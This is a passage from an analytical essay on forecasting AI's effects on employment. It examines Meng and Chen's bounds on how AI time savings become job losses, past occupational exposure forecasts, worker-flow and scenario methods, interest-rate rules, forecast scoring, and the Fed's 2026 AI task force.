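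2. Estimate how much each occupation uses AI. The survey does not report hours for individual occupations, so Meng and Chen assume that they are proportional to the exposure scores of Massenkoff and McCrory, which are based on Claude records. On this assumption, an occupation with a score of 0.5 does 23 percent of its work with AI.
3. Compare employment. Meng and Chen repeat a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale, using household survey data from early 2022 to early 2026. Employment in exposed occupations rose by 1.3 percent relative to the others, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 5.0 percent to a rise of 7.6 percent.
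4. Convert the lower end of the interval. If AI use is proportional to exposure, the exposed group does about 13 percentage points more of its work with AI. A 5.0 percent fall in employment would then be about 0.39 percent for each extra point of AI use.

The upper bound of 0.39 is higher than the benchmark of 0.36, so the null result does not rule out full conversion. Full conversion would have lowered exposed employment by about 4.6 percent relative to the rest, and the interval includes declines of up to 5.0 percent. A second comparison, modelled on work by Bharat Chandar, a co-author of the payroll study, gives an upper bound of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35, so it does not rule out full conversion either.

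Meng and Chen also examine 686 occupations in a larger official survey of employers. The bound is again above the benchmark, and the standard error would have to fall by 51 to 64 percent before they could rule out full conversion.

This result means only that a forecaster cannot cite these studies as proof that the time savings have left employment unchanged. It is not evidence that full conversion happened. The best estimate in the first comparison is a small rise in exposed employment, so the data are also consistent with AI having eliminated no jobs.

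If employers turned all of a 2.2 percent saving into job cuts, 2.2 percent of jobs would disappear. Unemployment would then rise by about 2 points if nobody who lost a job found other work or stopped looking. The national unemployment rate actually rose by 0.6 points. If employers did cut that many jobs, most of the people affected must have found other work or left the labour force, unless something else was lowering unemployment at the same time.

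### The assumptions behind the bound

The weakest assumption is that AI hours are proportional to exposure. The Budget Lab comparison could rule out full conversion only if AI hours rose with exposure at least 1.10 times as steeply as Meng and Chen assume. The only direct evidence comes from 22 broad occupational groups, where the slope is 0.23 instead of 1, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.56. Meng and Chen warn that averages for such broad groups do not establish the relation for individual occupations. But if 0.23 were right, the two groups in the Budget Lab comparison would differ much less in their use of AI, and the bound would rise from 0.39 to about 1.7, nearly five times the benchmark.

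They also assume that employment responds to AI use in the same way in every occupation, that the mix of occupations within each group stays fixed, that the people surveyed about AI resemble those in the employment data, and that displaced workers don't move into the comparison group. If displaced workers do move there, full conversion would produce a gap wider than 4.6 percent, and the data might rule it out after all. But many of those workers would then have jobs, so the finding would be weaker evidence about unemployment.

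Comparing exposed with unexposed occupations also assumes that both would have followed the same trend without AI. In the employer survey, exposed occupations did worse than others after 2022 when Meng and Chen left out controls for broad occupational groups. But they had also tended to do worse between 2016 and 2019, before the technology was available. Meng and Chen report that the recent relative decline among young workers in exposed jobs resembles what happened around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. A downturn affects some occupations more than others, so the comparison removes only part of its effect.

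Meng and Chen chose several parts of the method after seeing the results, such as which occupations to include, how to match old and new occupation codes, and how to weight them. They list these choices in an appendix. One late change, to the number of random resamples used to estimate the confidence interval, altered a conclusion. In a version that removes the trend from 2015 to 2019, the interval ruled out full conversion with 499 resamples. With 1,996,000, the bound became 0.38 and the interval no longer ruled it out. A result this close to the threshold could change again with another reasonable choice.

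They do not convert the 19 percent payroll gap into the same units, because they cannot match its occupations to their own data. They also do not convert Tucker's 12 percent decline in government records.

### The record of earlier exposure forecasts

Economists had scored occupations by their vulnerability before, and enough time has passed to compare some of those scores with what happened.

Blinder's *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007) ranked more than 800 occupations by how easily companies could move the work abroad. For example, a data-entry clerk can work anywhere, but a janitor has to be in the building. Blinder estimated that 22 to 29 percent of US jobs were offshorable or would become so within a decade or two. He did not estimate how many would actually move abroad, but he told an audience at the Chicago Fed that he expected offshoring to become "a very large phenomenon".

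*Overboard on Offshore Fears* (Ozimek, 2019) matched Blinder's offshoring risk scores to census data for 414 occupations and found no relation between risk and job growth over the following decade. The New York Times, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019), reported that of 26 occupations Blinder had called highly offshorable, 15 added jobs and 11 lost them, for a net loss of fewer than 200,000. Occupations in the next tier of risk added more than 1.5 million.

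Blinder had correctly identified work that people could do at a distance, but employers mostly used this to let Americans work from home. By 2017, working from home was more common in the occupations with high offshoring scores, and it had grown most in them. Ozimek worked for Upwork, a platform for hiring freelancers that benefits from enthusiasm about remote work, though the employment figures come from the Census Bureau. Because his test compared occupations with one another, it could not detect an effect that offshoring had on all of them.

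Carl Frey and Michael Osborne produced a well-known estimate in 2013 that computers put 47 percent of US jobs at high risk. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) explains how they reached it. Machine learning experts at an Oxford workshop assessed 70 occupations and decided that computers could fully automate 37 of them. Frey and Osborne then fitted a model that predicted those judgements from nine characteristics of each job, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They applied the model to 702 occupations and counted every worker in an occupation with an automation probability of 0.7 or more as at high risk within a decade or two.

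The 47 percent estimate therefore depends on quick judgements about 70 occupations. The experts classed accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although the official job description includes giving advice and interpreting records. They also assumed the necessary data would be available, but gathering information is a large part of many of these jobs.

Coelli and Borland tested the scores against US employment from 2013 to 2018. The scores added nothing to an older method that classifies jobs by whether they are routine and whether they are manual. ITIF's *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022) found that occupations with higher scores were only slightly more likely to lose jobs.

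Other research finds risk scores more useful for ranking occupations. *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Chicago Fed paper by Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), finds that from 2019 to 2024 employment did worse in occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated at high or moderate risk than in those they had rated at low risk. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* finds that employment grew by 6 percent in high-risk jobs and 18 percent in low-risk ones over about a decade.

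The OECD also compared whole countries and found the opposite pattern. Employment grew in all of them, and it grew faster in those that had faced more automation risk in 2012. A forecaster who used the occupational result to predict which countries would lose jobs would have got the direction wrong.

Frey and Osborne wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs computers would actually replace. Other researchers nevertheless used their probabilities to predict job losses in Australia, Japan, Germany and many other countries. The period they named runs to 2033, so some of the automation may still come, and AI has already overcome several of the obstacles they listed. Broady and colleagues note that writing, programming and customer service are now among the occupations most exposed to AI, although Frey and Osborne had rated many of them as relatively safe. Yet employment and wages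 grew between 2019 and 2024 in the occupations where Microsoft's Copilot is most useful, so an exposure score can be right about what a technology will be able to do and still forecast employment poorly.

### What a forecast would need

To get from exposure to unemployment, a forecaster needs to know how many hours AI saves in each occupation, how much more customers buy when the work becomes cheaper, and how quickly displaced workers find other jobs. The table shows the extra unemployment after two years for different elasticities of demand. It assumes that employers take those two years to turn the 2.2 percent of hours that AI saved by mid-2026 into lower staffing, that firms pass on the savings in lower prices, and that everyone displaced keeps looking for work.

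| Elasticity of demand | Jobs lost | Extra unemployment if 25% of the displaced find work each month | If 10% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| 1 | None | None | None |

The hours saved are the same in every row, so better exposure scores would not narrow this range at all.

Data on AI hours would be the easiest to improve. Meng and Chen ask the organisations that track AI's effect on jobs to publish AI hours by occupation, how those hours vary with exposure, and the weights behind their employment comparisons. Even with more precise employment figures, researchers would still be guessing how much more AI the exposed group uses.

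Demand is harder to measure. Researchers would need prices and sales for the services that exposed occupations produce, before and after firms adopted AI. Many of those services, such as a company's own bookkeeping, have no market price. The response of demand to price may also change over time. Customers might buy much more software when its price first falls but very little more after later cuts.

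The speed of reallocation already seems to be changing. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, combine household and employer surveys with measures of AI exposure and adoption. Since language models arrived, job-finding and job-switching rates have fallen more for workers with high exposure and adoption than for other groups. These workers have also changed what they do within their existing jobs more often, a form of reallocation without unemployment. A forecaster who relied on job-finding rates from before 2022 would overestimate how quickly displaced office workers now find new jobs, and one who looked only at moves between jobs would miss workers who adapted within their existing jobs.

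## What forecasting methods would hold up better?

Economists have proposed several forecasting methods that rely less on potential output, the natural rate of unemployment and relationships estimated in calmer times. The years 2022 to 2024 are a useful test of these methods because the standard ones did badly and we know what happened. The test is incomplete because the shock was a burst of inflation, not a technology that replaces workers.

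### Worker flows

In August 2026 the economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz of Money and Banking urged the Fed to pay more attention to the flows of people into and out of work. They pointed to Regis Barnichon and Andrew Figura, who used these flows to separate a temporary shortage of jobs from a change in the natural rate of unemployment.

As a simplified example, suppose 1.1 percent of workers leave or lose their jobs each month, the job-finding rate drops from 25 to 20 percent, and vacancies per unemployed person fall from 1 to 0.8. Steady-state unemployment rises from 4.2 to 5.2 percent. With σ at 0.38, the fall in vacancies per unemployed person would lower the job-finding rate only to 23 percent, which would put unemployment at 4.6 percent. The remaining 0.6 points come from poorer matching, which lower interest rates would do little to fix. However, AI could make this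 method's results misleading. Firms that need fewer people because software does the work will also post fewer vacancies, and the calculation would count that as an ordinary shortage of jobs.

In 2022 and 2023, flow data correctly pointed to a soft landing, but only as events unfolded. Forecasts of a hard landing depended on a jump in layoffs, and layoffs barely moved through the summer of 2023. Data on people entering the labour force would also have helped explain the Sahm rule's false alarm in 2024. Someone who watched hiring alone would have done worse. Hiring slowed sharply as fewer people quit, leaving fewer jobs to refill, and the slowdown looked much like the start of a recession.

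Flow data give little warning of changes in unemployment more than a few months away. Each month, the unemployment rate closes a share of its gap from the steady-state rate equal to the separation rate plus the job-finding rate (s + f). With separations at 1.1 percent and job finding at 30 percent, half the gap closes in under two months. If job finding fell to 15 percent, that would take about four months. Flow data therefore give somewhat more warning when displaced workers struggle to find new jobs, which is also when a warning matters most.

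Flow data are noisy, especially for the small groups that AI seems to affect first. Suppose a survey reaches 300 unemployed young people from exposed occupations each month, and a quarter of them find work. The margin of error on that month's job-finding rate is about 5 percentage points either way, so the survey could not reliably detect a fall from 25 to 22 percent. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would require combining more than six months of data.

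Flows also don't show what firms plan to do. At the end of 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted JPMorgan's chief US economist, Michael Feroli, as saying that hiring and layoffs were both low because businesses could not plan even six months ahead. If firms are postponing AI-related cuts until the next recession, as Goldman's economists suspect, flows will show little sign of those cuts until it starts.

### Scenarios with indicators named in advance

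Cecchetti and Schoenholtz think nobody can say with authority how large AI's effect will be. They want the Fed to set out a range of plausible paths, name the evidence that would make each path more or less likely, and report on that evidence on a fixed schedule.

They argue that unemployment would be a poor indicator because the economists in the Karger survey expect it to differ little between slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. The same economists expect large differences in the share of work hours that involve AI and in AI's share of electricity use. They also expect labour's share of national income to fall several percentage points further with rapid progress.

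Forecasters can already measure the share of work hours that involve AI, which rose from about 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 6.3 percent by mid-2026. By the end of 2030, it will reach about 12.5 percent if it keeps rising by the same number of points each year, or about 21 percent if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate. Experts expect 18 percent, so the data so far fit both their forecast and a much slower one.

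Cecchetti and Schoenholtz stress that economists disagree far more about what AI will do to the economy than about how fast it will improve, but the hours and electricity indicators mostly track how far AI has spread. Their second list, of evidence that nobody yet publishes regularly, is more relevant to that disagreement. It includes unit costs where firms use AI most, hiring by occupational exposure, hiring at AI-intensive firms, and prices and quantities from the same transactions. Price and quantity data together would show whether cheaper bookkeeping leads customers to buy more of it, which helps determine how many bookkeepers keep their jobs.

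Forecasters could have used this method in 2022. Figura and Waller had provided an indicator that July, when they wrote that a rise of 25 percent or more in separations would rule out a soft landing. In October, the Wall Street Journal's panel put the chance of a recession at 63 percent. Suppose the chance of a quarter without a rise in layoffs is 50 percent if a recession is coming and 90 percent if not. Each calm quarter then multiplies the odds of recession by 0.5/0.9. The probability falls to 49 percent after one quarter, 34 after two and 23 after three, by the summer of 2023. The two likelihoods are guesses, but writing them down in advance would have committed forecasters to revising on a schedule. In January 2023, after one calm quarter, the consensus was still about 60 percent.

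A scenario without a probability can't be proved wrong, and none of the Fed's three AI scenarios has one. Scenarios can also all miss the same possibility. *US Trends 2026* (2026), from the job site Indeed's research arm, Hiring Lab, built three scenarios for the end of 2026 from high, average and low forecasts of output growth, then used historical relationships to derive unemployment from each. Because only growth varied, none of the three could show strong growth alongside rising unemployment, as happened in 2025.

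### Interest-rate rules without an output gap

Central bankers could also depend less on forecasts. A conventional rule sets the interest rate partly by the output gap:

i = r* + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5(Y − Y*)

Here r* is the neutral interest rate, which neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. Orphanides and John Williams proposed a difference rule, which sets only the change in the rate. A simple version is

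Δi = 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5(g − g*)

where Δi is the change over a quarter, g is output growth over the past year and g* is the growth rate of potential output. The levels of potential output and the neutral rate drop out. According to Money and Banking, Orphanides found that real-time errors in the change in the output gap were about a tenth as large as errors in its level.

A difference rule would have helped in 2021. The measured gap showed slack, but the rule would have prescribed higher rates because output was growing far faster than its trend and inflation was rising. Its prescriptions for the following years look much less sensible. The table uses each year's outcomes and the 1.8 percent growth that Fed officials considered sustainable.

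| End of | Inflation | Growth | Rule's change for the quarter | Fed's change over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5.9% | 0.7% | +1.4 points | +1.0 point |
| 2023 | 2.8% | 3.1% | +1.05 points | −1.0 point |

At the end of 2023, the rule prescribed raising interest rates by about a point in a single quarter. Over the next year, the Fed cut rates by a point and inflation kept falling. The rule treated fast growth as excess demand, when much of it probably came from recovering supply and a growing labour force. It would have prescribed no change only if potential output had been growing by 3.9 percent. A rise that large would have put the soft landing at serious risk, though someone who blames the Fed for the last half-point of inflation could argue that the rule's strictness was justified.

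An AI boom would expose the same weakness. Suppose AI lifts potential growth from 2 to 3 percent and the Fed doesn't notice. The difference rule would add an unwarranted half-point to the interest rate every quarter until inflation fell 1 point below target, which would offset the error. The conventional rule would do more damage because its error in the level of potential output would grow each year. After five years it would set the rate 2.5 points too high, and by Orphanides's formula inflation would tend toward 5 points below target if nobody corrected the estimate.

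Warsh has promised "more robust rules" but doubts that any simple rule is reliable. In his August 2026 Jackson Hole speech, *In Our Time*, he said that the Fed observes only activity and has to infer what is happening to supply.

Cecchetti and Schoenholtz also recommend moving in smaller steps while the effects of AI are unclear, an idea that goes back to the economist William Brainard, and then moving decisively once the evidence arrives. Caution is risky if displacement is fast. In Imas and colleagues' model, employment changes gradually for years and then suddenly, so the evidence and the job losses would arrive together. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz reply that interest rates are far enough above zero for the Fed to act late. That is true of an ordinary downturn, but by the FRB/US estimate, a cut from the July 2026 level to zero would offset only about 0.7 points of unemployment. Training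 and income support would probably matter more in a large displacement, and governments cannot set those up in a quarter.

### Published error records

Cecchetti and Schoenholtz want the Fed to publish the revision history of its estimates of potential output, the neutral interest rate and the natural rate of unemployment alongside the current figures. Brookings' *Rethinking Fed operations*, a shorter version of their proposals, says this would help the public judge how much weight to give the estimates.

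The Fed already publishes the typical errors of its forecasts, so we can see how much such a record would have helped. For unemployment in 2023, past errors were a better guide to the uncertainty than disagreement among officials, whose individual forecasts were all too high. For growth, the outcome fell outside both the range based on past errors and the range of officials' forecasts.

A record of past errors shows how large they tend to be, but it seldom shows which direction the next one will take. From 2015 to 2019, first estimates of the output gap made the economy look stronger than it was. A forecaster who corrected for that pattern in 2021 would have concluded that there was even more slack than the first estimates showed, when there was probably none. The record also covers only past changes in trend, so it would understate the uncertainty if AI's effect on growth were much larger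 than any of those changes.

### Combining forecasts and keeping score

Averaging several forecasts cancels out errors that differ between forecasters, but in 2022 forecasters shared many of their errors. The recession probabilities from Bloomberg (100 percent), the Wall Street Journal (63), Yardeni (40) and Goldman (35) average about 60 percent, which gives a Brier score of 0.35. That is better than the four forecasters' average score of 0.42, but worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 percent.

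An average can also hide important disagreement. When Indeed Hiring Lab asked economists which occupations AI would affect most over the next year, software development appeared among both the biggest expected losers and winners. Averaging those answers would suggest little change for software developers, which few of those economists expect.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a project that scores forecasts about AI for accuracy. Its panel of 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists answers a survey roughly every month for three years. Members of the public and people with a strong forecasting record answer the same questions. Respondents explain their reasoning, and their pay depends partly on accuracy, through a scoring rule that rewards them for reporting what they believe. The Brier score, where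 lower is better, is one such rule. Someone who believes an event has a 20 percent chance expects a score of 0.16 if they say 20 percent, 0.20 if they say it will not happen and 0.25 if they say 50 percent.

In 2025 the panel's median expert gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by the end of 2027, and a 20 percent chance by 2030. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof, found with the company's AI, of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). That resolves the question, so the 10 percent forecast scores 0.81 and the 20 percent forecast 0.64.

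That is one event, but experts had made similar errors before. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs LEAP, collected forecasts on 172 questions from 169 specialists and skilled forecasters. By 2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the skilled forecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the progress AI then made on four benchmarks, and the specialists 24.6 percent. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy considerably, but individuals did no better than two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend.

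A forecast of no change in unemployment would have done well in the soft landing. Unemployment averaged 3.6 percent at the end of 2022, so this forecast would have been 0.2 points too low for the end of 2023, while the Fed's was 0.8 points too high. For the end of 2024, both would have been off by half a point. But the same method would have missed the whole of the 2009 recession, and it would fail if AI displaced workers quickly.

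Scoring will not soon show whose long-run forecasts to trust. In the 2022 study, accuracy on short-run questions had no relation to people's views about long-run risks. LEAP is due to end in 2028, so someone else may have to score its forecasts for 2030. Small differences in wording matter too. The first LEAP report gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23 percent chance, but the question asked how panel members would judge progress in that year. The Forecasting Research Institute revised the report after readers pointed out the error, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

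Public forecasting sites offer a quicker alternative. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* updates its figures whenever a participant changes a forecast, and it forecasts employment directly instead of deriving it from output. Its median forecast puts US employment 1 percent above today's level by 2027, 0.5 percent below it in 2030 and 4 percent below it in 2035. If the labour force stayed the same size, unemployment would be near 4.7 percent in 2030 and 8 percent in 2035, though some people would stop looking for work, which would lower those rates.

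The date of a forecast matters as much as its accuracy. On Good Judgment Open's question *What will be the US civilian unemployment rate (U3) for December 2024?*, the crowd gave a 65 percent probability to the correct range, 4.0 to 4.2 percent. But that was its final forecast, made after the month had ended, so it is little evidence of what the crowd would have expected in 2022.

### The Fed's task force

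In June 2026 Warsh announced five task forces to review how the Fed works, including one on productivity and jobs that could adopt some of these proposals. Its remit is to assess the economic impact of new general-purpose technologies, including AI, to inform policy. Its leaders are Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; Asha Sharma, a Microsoft executive who runs Xbox; and Charles Jones of Anthropic, a co-author of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios.

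Senators objected at a hearing in July. FedScoop's *Fed won't outsource AI decisions to task force helmed by tech titans* (2026) reports that Tina Smith of Minnesota asked whether anyone on the task force had labour market experience, and whether workers would trust people likely to get richer from AI. Warsh called the first question fair and replied that Jones had studied how technology affects labour markets, that the task force would hear from workers and employers, and that he and his 18 colleagues would make the decisions. In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Warnock, six senators asked him to add people with no financial ties to AI who could speak for workers before the group made any recommendations.

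Financial ties do not necessarily lead tech leaders to exaggerate AI's effects. At a San Francisco Fed conference on 16 November, Andreessen predicted that "both utopians and the doomers are going to be disappointed". *How tech leaders could shape the Fed's thinking on AI* (Brown, 2026) describes his argument that regulation will keep AI from transforming health care, education and housing, which would limit both job losses and growth. Technology investors also benefit if policymakers conclude that regulation is the main obstacle. Jones attended but did not speak, because Anthropic is preparing to go public.

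Much of the evidence at the conference came from executives. The head of the lender Affirm said AI had made its engineers five times as productive, and a hospital chief said it saved some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day. Such accounts show what AI can do inside a firm, but not whether the firm's customers buy more or where its former workers go. If the task force named its indicators in advance and published the results, outsiders could check its conclusions no matter who led it.

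Warsh said at Jackson Hole that the group's advice would not affect current interest-rate decisions. He asked all five groups to report by the end of 2026 but warned in October that some might be late.
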